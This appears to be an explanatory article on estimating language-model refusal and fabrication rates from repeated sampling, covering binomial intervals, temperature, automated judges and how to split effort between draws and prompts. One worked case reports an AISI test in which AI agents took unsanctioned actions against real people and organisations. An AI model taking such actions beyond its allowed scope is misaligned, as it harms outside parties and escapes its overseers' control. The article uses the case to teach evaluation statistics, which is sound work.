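# Measuring refusal and fabrication rates by repeated sampling: what the number of draws and the output token cap do to the result

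## What a refusal or fabrication rate measures

A refusal rate is the share of a language model's responses that decline a request. A fabrication rate is the share that present invented facts, sources or actions as real, such as a citation to a nonexistent article or a claim to have run a test that was never run. Evaluators use both rates to compare different models and successive versions of the same model. Whether a high refusal rate is good depends on the prompts. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) separates the refusal of harmful requests from "over-refusal", the refusal of harmless ones.

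A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a single response may be a poor guide to what the model does with that prompt. Evaluators therefore take repeated draws. A draw is one response that the model generates independently from a fixed prompt under fixed settings, and k is the number of draws per prompt. The per-prompt probability, p, is the chance that one draw on a given prompt shows the behaviour being measured, such as refusal or fabrication. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they estimate it. Wang and colleagues take 40 draws for each pairing of model and prompt and treat the number of passes as a binomial count, like the number of heads in 40 tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. They then divide the count by 40 to estimate p.

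### From prompt to percentage

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, uses the term "evaluation protocol" for the whole procedure of choosing items, formatting prompts, querying the model and scoring its outputs. The guidance does not cover refusal testing or evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Measuring refusals still involves the same steps, and *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) describes a study in enough detail to follow each one.

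Larsen sent 876 harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen used no system prompt, the standing instructions that a product usually places before the user's text.

From each prompt the model builds its response one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At every step the model computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the software picks the next token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) describes. Temperature is the setting that controls how random this choice is. The software divides every score z by the temperature T, which gives token i the probability

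exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose the model can choose between only two tokens, whose scores differ by one. The higher-scoring token is drawn 73% of the time at T = 1 and 88% of the time at T = 0.5. At T = 0 the software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A single early token can change how a response is labeled, since one that opens with "Sorry" usually gets a different label from one that opens with "Sure".

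A random seed is the number that starts the software's random-number generator, so reusing a seed repeats the same random picks. Larsen ran each prompt at temperatures of 0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0 with five seeds each, for 20 responses per prompt per model and 70,080 in all. Only the five responses at one temperature are draws in the strict sense, because pooling all 20 mixes four temperatures.

Generation stops when the model produces a special token that marks the end of the response or when it hits the token cap, the maximum number of tokens it may generate. A response that ends at the cap is truncated, and the truncation rate is the share of draws that end this way. Larsen set the cap at 512 tokens. The study's table of settings lists the cap but no truncation rate, so readers can't tell how many labels are based on unfinished responses.

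The last instrument is the judge, which is the rule, classifier or language model that labels each response. To compare the four models, Larsen used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. It received the request and the response and returned one of three labels: REFUSE if the model had declined, PARTIAL if it had given limited help with warnings, and COMPLY if it had answered the request. It labeled 79.3% of responses from one of the four models, Llama 3.1 8B, as REFUSE. Fabrication is often harder to judge because the text of a response doesn't show whether the article it cites exists, so the judge needs something outside the response to check it against.

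### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical outputs

An evaluator can't rely on a single response at temperature zero, as they could if computers did exact arithmetic. Computers round numbers, and with rounded numbers (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), so the order in which a program adds numbers can affect the last digits of the result.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains how this affects the output users receive. A server processes many people's requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. The low-level programs that do the arithmetic change their order of addition with the batch size, so a request's token scores depend very slightly on how many other requests arrive at the same time. If the two top tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in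 the last digit can swap them, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains, and two runs of the same prompt may produce different text from that token on. Fixing the seed doesn't prevent this because a seed controls the random picks, and *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that reproducible arithmetic is a separate requirement.

Thinking Machines Lab tested the effect by asking a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the 103rd, where 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City". When the arithmetic kept the same order of addition whatever the batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical, but generation was slower (42 seconds against 26 in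 a separate test on a smaller model).

Responses to the same prompt can differ in wording and still get the same label. At temperature zero, Larsen got five byte-identical responses for 73.4% of prompts from Llama 3.1 8B and 17.6% from Qwen 2.5 7B. The label changed among the five on only 5.1% of prompts for Llama and 9.2% for Qwen, and a few of those changes came from the judge. The label probably changes mainly in borderline cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the numerical variation in token probabilities and found it negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant between 0.2 and 0.8.

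Even a perfectly repeatable run at temperature zero would measure only what the model does under greedy decoding. Many users use the model at other settings. For example, the default temperature in Ollama, a program for running models on one's own machine, is 0.8. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) accept deterministic decoding as a control but argue against relying on it alone, because it suppresses the variation that users would see.

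### Three quantities that share a name

There are at least three ways to turn the labels into one number. As an example, a model might refuse four prompts with probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 1. We assume for now that the judge makes no mistakes and that the only labels are "refusal" and "no refusal".

| Prompt | Per-prompt probability of refusal | Is refusal the modal response? | Chance of at least one refusal in 10 draws |
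|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | no | 0% |
| B | 0.1 | no | 65.1% |
| C | 0.6 | yes | 99.99% |
| D | 1 | yes | 100% |
| All four | behaviour rate: 42.5% | modal share: 50% | any-of-10 rate: about 66% |

The behaviour rate is the average of the per-prompt probabilities, here (0 + 0.1 + 0.6 + 1) / 4 = 42.5%. It is the probability of getting a refusal when someone picks one of these prompts at random and sends it once.

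The modal response is the category that a model gives most often to a prompt, and the modal share is the fraction of prompts on which that category is the behaviour of interest, such as refusal. The 50% in the table counts prompt C the same as prompt D, although the model answers C four times in ten. It also leaves out the occasional refusals on B. With three labels, as in Larsen's study, a response can be modal with little more than a third of the draws.

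The any-of-k rate is the share of prompts on which at least one of k draws shows the behaviour. It fits the case of a user who keeps asking. If one draw shows the behaviour with probability p, it fails to show it with probability 1 − p, and k independent draws all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^k.

For prompt B and ten draws this is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%. The any-of-10 rate is the average of the four results. Averaging the probabilities first and putting that average, 0.425, into the formula gives 99.6%, which is far too high because it treats prompt A as one that the model sometimes refuses.

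An any-of-k rate means little without its k. For the four prompts, the any-of-k refusal rate is 42.5% at k = 1 and about 66% at k = 10, and it approaches 75% as k grows because three of the four prompts can produce a refusal. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a behaviour with a probability of 1% per attempt, which has about a 60% chance of appearing at least once in 90 attempts, although the model hasn't changed. The any-of-k rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts refusals or non-refusals. The behaviour rates for the two add up to 100%, but the any-of-10 rates for the same four prompts are about 66% for refusal and about 75% for non-refusal, which add up to more than 100% because ten draws on prompt B or C can contain both.

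Confusion between these quantities has affected published comparisons. Researchers who study jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, report an "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported a rate of 0.89 for one method and 0.31 for a rival. The first method had 392 responses per prompt and in effect needed only one to succeed, while the rival had a single response. A prompt with a 1% chance of success per draw would count as a success for the first method about 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues also found that different papers use the label "Top-1" for different quantities.

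They also ran their own experiment on Llama 2 chat models, with 100 harmful prompts, 49 combinations of sampling settings and 49 draws from each combination. The average single-draw success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of prompts with at least one success in 49 draws rose with temperature. The average did not reflect a change in the spread of per-prompt probabilities. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others rose from practically zero to slightly above it, and over 49 draws even a small probability per draw gives a much larger chance of at least one success.

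Within-prompt variance is the variation among draws on the same prompt, and in the example only B and C have any. Between-prompt variance is the variation in per-prompt probability across prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from NIST, the US standards institute, describes two reasoning tasks on which a set of models averaged roughly 83%. The models were more consistent on each question in one task than in the other, but they also varied more from question to question.

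NIST distinguishes between a figure that describes the fixed set of questions in a test and one that estimates performance on the wider population of similar questions. This distinction applies to all three quantities. The 42.5% above is exact for prompts A to D but is a very weak guide to the rate on a fifth prompt.

### Random and systematic error

An evaluator who takes one draw from each of the four prompts can only measure a rate of 25%, 50% or 75%, with chances of 36%, 58% and 6%, and never 42.5%. This scatter is random error, and more draws reduce it. The standard deviation of the measured rate is about 14 percentage points with one draw per prompt and about 1.4 with a hundred.

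With enough draws the measured rate settles down. The value it settles on is the judge's average label for whatever text the settings allowed the model to produce, and this may differ from the true rate. The difference is systematic error. Chouldechova and colleagues write it out for a judge that catches a share TPR of the responses that really show the behaviour and wrongly flags a share FPR of those that don't. If the true rate is α, the expected reading is

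TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

This expression does not include the number of draws. In the paper's example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is 80% accurate on each but makes different kinds of mistakes. The measured rate averages 46% for one system and 60% for the other.

In Larsen's data, two judges labelled the same responses from Llama 3.1 8B. The refusal rate was 83.1% with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge and 79.3% with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Each rate is based on about 17,500 responses, so the random error from sampling is well below one point. The gap of almost four points comes from the judges, and more draws would leave it roughly unchanged. No person labelled the responses, so the data don't show which judge is more accurate. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements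 on a representative sample.

The measured rate can depend heavily on how responses are scored. Nguyen and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B 100 times on each of 50 harmful requests and counted a request as a success if any draw passed. A keyword rule, which passes any response that lacks a listed refusal phrase, gave a success rate of 100%. A language-model judge that also scored how specific and convincing the answer was gave 50%, and an informal reading by hand gave about 42%. Some responses were incoherent text that only repeated words from the request.

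A judge can also add random error. Larsen found 154 prompts on which Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses at temperature zero, and the Claude judge still returned mixed labels on 9 of them. In a behaviour rate, such fluctuations tend to average out over many draws, but a mistake that the judge makes every time stays in the result. A token cap can cause consistent error too. If it cuts off every response before an invented source would have appeared, more draws won't reveal the fabrication.

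## How precisely k draws fix the rate on one prompt

The model in the earlier example refuses prompt B with probability 0.1. An evaluator who takes ten draws will see no refusals 35% of the time, one refusal 39% of the time, two 19% of the time and three or more 7% of the time. The estimated refusal rate could easily come out at 0%, 10% or 20%.

### The binomial model

These percentages come from the binomial distribution. If the draws are independent, their probabilities multiply, so any particular sequence with x refusals in k draws has probability pˣ(1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ. Many sequences contain the same number of refusals. Writing C(k, x) for the number of ways to choose which x of the k draws are refusals, the chance of exactly x refusals is

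C(k, x) pˣ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ˣ.

There are 45 ways to get exactly two refusals in ten draws. Each has probability 0.1² × 0.9⁸, or about 0.43%, so together they give the 19% above. This calculation is valid only if p is the same on every draw and the draws are independent.

The standard error, which is the typical distance between the estimated rate and the true one, follows in three steps. Score each draw 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The variance of one score is p(1 − p). Variances of independent scores add up, so the number of refusals in k draws has variance kp(1 − p). Dividing the count by k to get a rate divides the variance by k², and the square root of the result is

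√(p(1 − p) / k).

For prompt B and ten draws, the standard error is 9.5 percentage points. It is largest when p is 0.5, at 15.8 points for ten draws, 7.9 for the 40 that Wang and colleagues take, and 5 for a hundred. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of k, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

### Intervals for a small number of draws

Evaluators usually report the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range computed from the data that should contain the true rate in 95% of repetitions of the experiment. The coverage of the procedure that computes the interval is the share of repetitions in which the interval actually contains the true rate.

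The textbook interval relies on the central limit theorem, which holds that the average of many independent observations approximately follows a normal distribution. About 95% of a normal distribution lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. Anthropic, in its advice on a statistical approach to model evaluations, therefore tells researchers to add and subtract 1.96 standard errors from the score. The true p is unknown, so the evaluator puts the estimate p̂ into the standard error:

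p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / k).

Statisticians call this the Wald interval, and evaluators can use it to plan how many draws to take. If the true rate is near 50%, a margin of 10 points either way requires about 97 draws, and a margin of 5 points requires about 385.

With few draws, this interval can give absurd results. If none of ten draws is a refusal, p̂ and the estimated standard error are both 0, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. If one of the ten is a refusal, it runs from −8.6% to 28.6%. On prompt B, where the true rate is 10%, ten draws contain no refusals 35% of the time, and the interval then misses the true rate. The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true rate only about 65% of the time. Even with a hundred draws, coverage is only about 63% when the true rate is 1%.

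The Wilson interval avoids this by changing which standard error it uses. For each candidate value of p, it computes the standard error that p itself would produce and keeps the candidate if the observed rate lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. Take no refusals in ten draws. A true rate of 20% would have a standard error of 12.6 points, so the observed 0% is 1.6 standard errors away and 20% stays in. A true rate of 30% would have a standard error of 14.5 points, so 0% is 2.1 standard errors away and 30% drops out. The exact limits solve the quadratic equation

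(p̂ − p)² = z² p(1 − p) / k,

with z = 1.96, and the solutions are

[p̂ + z²/2k ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/k + z²/4k²)] / (1 + z²/k).

For no refusals in ten draws, the upper limit of the Wilson interval is 27.8%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, explains the middle of the interval as a weighted average of p̂ and one half, as though the evaluator had added z² (about four) imaginary draws, half of them showing the behaviour. These shift the interval considerably when there are 30 real draws but hardly at all when there are 300. For an observed rate of 88% and a sample size of 30, Anglin's Wald interval is 76.3–99.6% and the Wilson interval is 71.9–95.5%. At a sample size of 300, the Wald interval is 84.3–91.7% and the Wilson interval is 83.8–91.2%.

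The Clopper–Pearson interval does without the normal distribution and uses the binomial probabilities directly. Its upper limit is the rate at which a count as low as the observed one, or lower, would have a 2.5% chance. Its lower limit is the rate at which a count as high or higher would have a 2.5% chance. The results for ten draws are:

| Refusals in 10 draws | Wald | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
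|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 27.8% | 0% to 30.8% |
| 1 | −8.6% to 28.6% | 1.8% to 40.4% | 0.3% to 44.5% |
| 5 | 19.0% to 81.0% | 23.7% to 76.3% | 18.7% to 81.3% |
| 10 | 100% to 100% | 72.2% to 100% | 69.2% to 100% |

Clopper–Pearson coverage never falls below 95% as long as the binomial model holds, but the intervals are wider than Wilson intervals. Wilson coverage is close to 95% on average but can fall below it. With ten draws and a true rate of 1.7%, for example, even one refusal gives a Wilson interval that starts above the true rate, so coverage is only about 84%. An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage for a rare and serious behaviour has reason to accept the wider interval.

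*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using the textbook Wald interval for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred items. In each experiment, they picked 100 true rates, in the simplest case uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they simulated 200 datasets at sample sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. Even at a sample size of 100, the 95% Wald interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed data many times and measures the spread of the results, also fell short. It can't help when the observed count is zero, because resampling ten zeros produces only zeros.

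They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. The Bayesian interval starts from a distribution in which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible and updates it with the data. After x occurrences in k draws, the updated distribution is Beta(1 + x, 1 + k − x), and the interval covers its middle 95%.

Bowyer and colleagues studied a model's accuracy over many questions, but the same formulas apply to repeated draws on one prompt. The 92.5% is also an average over all true rates. Many rates that safety evaluators care about are close to 0 or 1, where the calculations for prompt B show how much worse the Wald interval does.

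Bowyer and colleagues agree that the central limit theorem works well when its assumptions hold. They still prefer other methods because, they argue, it is hard to say in advance how large a sample is large enough, and the alternatives are just as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. For a single rate this seems right, since the Wilson interval takes one line of code.

The closest thing to a reply to Bowyer and colleagues is Arawjo's *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). Arawjo ran simulations for samples of 15 to 100 and also recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate, with a strong warning against the bootstrap. But for comparing two models on the same questions, Arawjo found that an adjusted Wald interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method, which deteriorates beyond about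 125 questions.

Arawjo's software reports no statistics for samples below 15, a cutoff that the paper describes as only loosely informed by its simulations. But Bowyer and colleagues found that Wilson intervals performed well at sample sizes of 3 and 10. A minimum sample size seems unnecessary for the rate on one prompt, because the Clopper–Pearson coverage guarantee holds at any k. However, five or ten draws produce an interval too wide to support many conclusions.

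*Not the Same Protector* (2026) uses Wilson intervals to compare Claude, Gemini and GPT models under different deployment conditions, with 30 responses for each combination of model and condition. The interval is 0% to 11.4% for a behaviour that appeared in none of the 30 responses, and 88.6% to 100% for one that appeared in all 30. The study uses a single scenario. According to the paper, the intervals cover only the sampling variation within one combination and support no conclusions about other scenarios.

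Sampling error also matters when evaluators use a measured rate to select prompts. Wang and colleagues keep a prompt in their test bank if at least one of nine reference models passes it between 20% and 80% of the time. A model that passes 8 of its 40 draws is exactly on the 20% boundary, but the Wilson interval for its pass rate runs from about 10% to 35%, so chance will decide whether some such prompts are included.

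### What zero occurrences show

A behaviour that never appears in k draws may still have a substantial probability. To find out how large it could be, set the chance of no occurrences, (1 − p)ᵏ, equal to 5% and solve for p. This gives the one-sided 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k).

If none of the draws is a refusal, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the refusal rate is 45% after 5 draws, 26% after 10, 14% after 20 and 3% after 100. When k is above about 20, 3/k gives nearly the same number (the rule of three). The bound after 10 draws is lower than the 30.8% in the table because the table's two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% at the upper end.

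The bound means that if the true rate were above 26%, ten draws without a refusal would happen less than 5% of the time. This is different from a 95% probability that the true rate is below 26%, which would require a starting assumption about which rates are plausible. With the uniform assumption that Bowyer and colleagues use, there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 23.8% after ten draws without a refusal. An evaluator with good reason to expect refusals to be rare would get a lower figure, but the difference would come from that expectation rather than from the ten draws.

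A single correctly labeled refusal proves that refusal is possible under the settings used, but draws without a refusal can't prove it impossible, however many there are. For rates far below 3/k, evaluators need other methods, which a later section describes.

### How many draws it takes to see a behaviour once

The same equation also shows how many draws an evaluator needs in order to have a good chance of seeing a behaviour. The chance of at least one occurrence is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, so a 95% chance requires

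k ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

At a rate of 10% this gives 28.4, so the evaluator needs 29 draws. A rate of 1% requires 299 draws, and a rate of 0.1% requires 2,995.

| Draws | Upper bound if none shows the behaviour | Chance of seeing a 10% behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1% behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45.1% | 41.0% | 4.9% |
| 10 | 25.9% | 65.1% | 9.6% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 87.8% | 18.2% |
| 29 | 9.8% | 95.3% | 25.3% |
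| 100 | 3.0% | over 99.9% | 63.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

A number of draws large enough to show that a behaviour occurs is often too small to estimate its rate precisely. For example, if one of 29 draws is a refusal, the Wilson interval for the refusal rate runs from 0.6% to 17.2%.

An evaluator also has to fix the number of draws before sampling starts. Suppose someone keeps sampling prompt B until the first refusal appears and then reports one divided by the number of draws. Some attempts will stop after the first draw and give a rate of 100%. Over many attempts, the reported rate averages about 26%, more than twice the true 10%.

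### A worked case with 122 agent runs

In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that AI agents had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one of its tests. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an agent must solve a security challenge. It tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs.

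Counted by run, 10 of 122 runs contain at least one such action, an estimated rate of 8.2% with a Wilson interval of 4.5% to 14.4%.

The 19 actions can't go into the same formula because the binomial model requires one yes-or-no result per trial, and a run can contain any number of actions. The actions also depended on each other, since an agent that has started on a course of action is likely to continue it. AISI writes that the 19 cases "were not separate incidents" and that most came from one sustained line of activity by one agent. Dividing 19 by 122 anyway would give 15.6%, with an interval of 10.2% to 23.0%, which excludes the 8.2% of runs that were affected.

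Even with runs as the unit, the model fits poorly because the runs did not all have the same probability. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had 43 runs and 17 of the actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had 35 runs and 2 actions, both in the same run. So 9 of the 10 affected runs were Mythos 5 runs, and the other five models, with 44 runs combined, had none.

| Model | Affected runs | Rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
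| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 11.4% to 35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.5% to 14.5% |
| Five other models | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0% to 8.0% |
| All seven | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.5% to 14.4% |

The pooled 8.2% depends on how many runs each model happened to get. Weighting the seven models equally gives an average of 3.4%, which is below the pooled interval. Both figures average across models, so neither describes any one model.

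The tasks also varied, because the runs were spread over two ranges. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. Splitting the figures by model does not separate these different conditions.

The runs were not independent either. Later agents found and used material that an earlier one had left behind, so an unsanctioned action in one run could make one in a later run more likely. If, for illustration, this dependence left the 122 runs with only as much information as 61 independent ones, the interval around 8.2% would widen to about 3.6% to 17.8%.

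AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. It says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other contexts. The interval doesn't measure that likelihood, because it covers only chance variation under the test conditions.

### What breaks independence

Dependence between draws is usually harder to see with ordinary prompts. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) models repeated responses as independent trials but calls this a practical approximation. Shared model state, temporary effects in the serving system and rate limiting could all make responses resemble each other, which would make the computed uncertainty too small.

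Even a weak link can matter. If every pair of draws has correlation ρ, the variance of the estimated rate is

[p(1 − p) / k] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

With 100 draws and a correlation ρ of only 0.05, the variance is almost six times as large as the binomial formula implies, so the draws give about as much information as 17 independent ones. A thousand draws would be equivalent to fewer than 20, because the number of equivalent independent draws cannot exceed 1/ρ.

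There are four common causes:

- **Cached responses.** Some software stores the answer to a request and returns the stored copy when the same request arrives again. A hundred copies of one response amount to a single draw. Evaluators can check for this by counting identical texts, since long responses sampled at an ordinary temperature should rarely match word for word.
- **Reused seeds.** Rerunning an experiment with the same five seeds adds almost no new information. This can happen by accident when a script restarts after a crash.
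- **Shared serving conditions.** Draws that the evaluator sends in one burst may reach the same machines under the same load. Load can slightly change the token scores, as Thinking Machines Lab showed, and a temporary fault could affect a whole group of responses. Spreading the draws over several sessions makes it less likely that one unusual period dominates the result.
- **Model updates during a run.** A provider may change the model, its system prompt or its filters without changing the name that users call. If the refusal rate on a prompt is 5% for the first 50 draws and 25% for the next 50, the evaluator will measure about 15%, which was never the rate of either version. Recording the version and the time of each draw makes it possible to compare the two halves.

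When draws come in groups, evaluators can compute the interval with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups instead of single responses. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) reports both cluster bootstrap and Wilson intervals for models playing games, where the trials in one condition shared a prompt, a game and a sampled history of earlier moves. The cluster intervals were a median of 4.1 times as wide as the Wilson intervals for individual models, and 7.6 times as wide for the pooled estimate.

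Much of that widening probably reflects differences between conditions. Draws can share a prompt when the goal is to estimate the rate on that prompt, because the prompt is part of what defines p. An evaluator who wants to draw conclusions about other prompts also has to account for the variation between prompts.

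## Whether to add draws or prompts

An evaluator who can collect 1,000 responses could send 100 prompts ten times each or 1,000 prompts once each. A behaviour rate is an average over prompts, so its error depends on which prompts are in the test as well as on random variation among the draws. The intervals for a single prompt reflect only the variation among draws, so they aren't enough to choose between the two designs.

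### The variance of an average

Suppose an evaluator picks n prompts at random from a large population of similar prompts and takes k draws on each. The between-prompt variance is σ_b², and the mean within-prompt variance, the average of p(1 − p), is σ_w².

The measured rate on one prompt misses the population average for two reasons. The prompt's own p differs from the average, which contributes a variance of σ_b². The k draws also scatter around p, which contributes σ_w²/k on average. The scatter averages zero whatever p is, so the two deviations are uncorrelated and their variances add. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the sum by n:

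variance of the measured rate = σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nk).

More prompts shrink both terms, while more draws shrink only the within-prompt term. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the paper behind Anthropic's advice on confidence intervals, introduced many evaluators to this decomposition, but the mathematics comes from much older work in survey sampling.

One draw per prompt is enough for an unbiased estimate of the behaviour rate. The expected label of a single draw is that prompt's p, so the expected average of one draw from each of n prompts is their average p. The evaluator learns very little about any one prompt, but the errors tend to cancel in the average.

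For example, a model might never refuse 80 of 100 prompts, refuse 10 half the time and always refuse the other 10. The behaviour rate is then 15%. The average of p² is (10 × 0.25 + 10 × 1)/100 = 0.125, so the between-prompt variance is 0.125 − 0.15² = 0.1025. Only the 10 prompts it refuses half the time have any within-prompt variance, so the mean across all 100 is 10 × 0.25/100 = 0.025.

| Design | Standard error for the wider population | Standard error for these prompts only |
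|---|---|---|
| 100 prompts, 1 draw each | 3.6 points | 1.6 points |
| 100 prompts, 10 draws each | 3.2 points | 0.5 points |
| 100 prompts, 100 draws each | 3.2 points | 0.16 points |
| 1,000 prompts in the same mix, 1 draw each | 1.1 points | 0.5 points |

The last column leaves out the between-prompt term. That column applies when the prompts in the test are the only ones that matter, for example when a developer checks every new version against the same fixed list. For a claim about harmful requests in general, using ten times as many draws reduces the error only from 3.6 to 3.2 points, while using ten times as many prompts reduces it to 1.1 points.

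The wider population of prompts is often poorly defined, since few evaluators draw their prompts at random from any larger set. In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) concede this about their own test, which used the most recent problems on the programming site LeetCode. They report both kinds of error.

### Computing the error from the labels

To estimate the standard error for the wider population, the evaluator averages the draws on each prompt, takes the standard deviation of those n averages and divides by √n. This covers both terms without separating them. For the fixed set, the evaluator computes p̂(1 − p̂) × k/(k − 1) for each prompt, averages the results, divides by nk and takes the square root. The factor k/(k − 1) corrects p̂(1 − p̂), which tends to understate the variation when there are few draws.

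Pooling all 1,000 labels from 100 prompts and ten draws in the binomial formula gives an error of √(0.15 × 0.85/1,000), or 1.1 points. This is about a third of the correct error for the population and more than twice the correct error for the fixed set. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in real results. They ran 16 models on 99 problems, five times under each of two prompt templates, at a temperature of 0.3. The pooled interval was typically about half as wide as it should have been for new problems and twice as wide for those 99. With intervals that allowed for new problems, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

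The fixed-set formula divides by zero at k = 1, and single draws don't contain enough information to estimate the fixed-set error. The example would average 15 refusals in 100 single draws, but so would a model that refuses every prompt with probability 0.15. The fixed-set error is 1.6 points in the example and 3.6 points for the other model. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem, mainly to learn how the variance splits between problems and runs.

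### The effective number of samples

Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, express the limit on extra draws as a single number. They define the effective number of samples as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two draws on the same randomly chosen prompt.

The limit of 1/ρ is the same as for cached responses and shared servers, but here ρ has a different cause. Two draws on one prompt can be perfectly independent, given that prompt, and still agree more often than draws on two different prompts, because they share the same p. In that case

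ρ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ_w²).

In the example this is 0.1025/0.1275, or 0.80. Taking ten draws per prompt instead of one improves precision as much as having 1.21 times as many prompts, and more draws can't raise that factor above 1.24.

Bay and Yearick estimated ρ at about 0.4 to 0.6 from published logs in which models attempted mathematics problems up to 10,000 times each. They conclude that 10,000 draws per problem give about as much information on the benchmark average as two independent draws. Most of the gain comes from the first few draws. At ρ = 0.5, five draws are worth 1.67 independent draws, out of a possible 2.

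The LeetCode data provide an independent check. Zhou and colleagues measured the largest factor by which repetition can reduce the variance, 1 + σ_w²/σ_b², which equals 1/ρ. Its median was 1.34, with a range from 1.05 to 1.71, so for the median model even unlimited runs would narrow the interval by only 14%. The gain is small because about 80% of problems were passed on all five runs or failed on all five, leaving little variation between runs to average out.

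So the claim holds up on these tests, and on LeetCode the limit is even lower than Bay and Yearick's figures would suggest. But it depends heavily on the mix of prompts:

| Prompts | ρ | Limit on the worth of k draws | Most that draws can narrow the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 100-prompt example | 0.80 | 1.24 | 10% |
| Zhou and colleagues, median model | 0.74 | 1.34 | 14% |
| Bay and Yearick's logs | 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.7 to 2.5 | 23% to 37% |
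| Probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.33 | 3 | 42% |
| Probabilities spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.12 | 8.3 | 65% |

The even spread from 0 to 1 is Miller's example. The last row is closer to a test of borderline prompts, like the one Wang and colleagues set out to build. On such a test, a fifth or tenth draw is still worth taking.

The claim that ten thousand draws are worth two does not apply to the rate on one prompt or the average over a fixed set of prompts. Bay and Yearick checked whether draws on the same problem depend on each other, using a log with five separate sessions of 256 attempts per problem. After accounting for the problem, the remaining correlation was about 0.0007, so 256 draws are worth about 217 independent ones.

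Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove the within-prompt variance. If the prompts' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the between-prompt variance is 1/12 and the mean within-prompt variance is 1/6. In a simple one-token test, greedy decoding turns every probability above one half into 1 and every other into 0. This removes the within-prompt variance but triples the between-prompt variance to 1/4, which equals the old total. The estimate is no more precise than one from a single draw per prompt at the original temperature, and taking more draws can no longer improve it. Lowering the temperature can also change the rate itself, as in another of Miller's examples, where the average rises from 67% to 75%.

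Measurements in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) are consistent with this. Wang compared models on a code-reasoning test at two temperatures. Most of the variation was between draws at 0.8 and between questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

### Prompts that come from the same source

The decomposition assumes that the n prompts are independent, but many tests contain families of related prompts, such as ten rewordings of one harmful request. If the model responds to all ten alike, they provide little more information than one.

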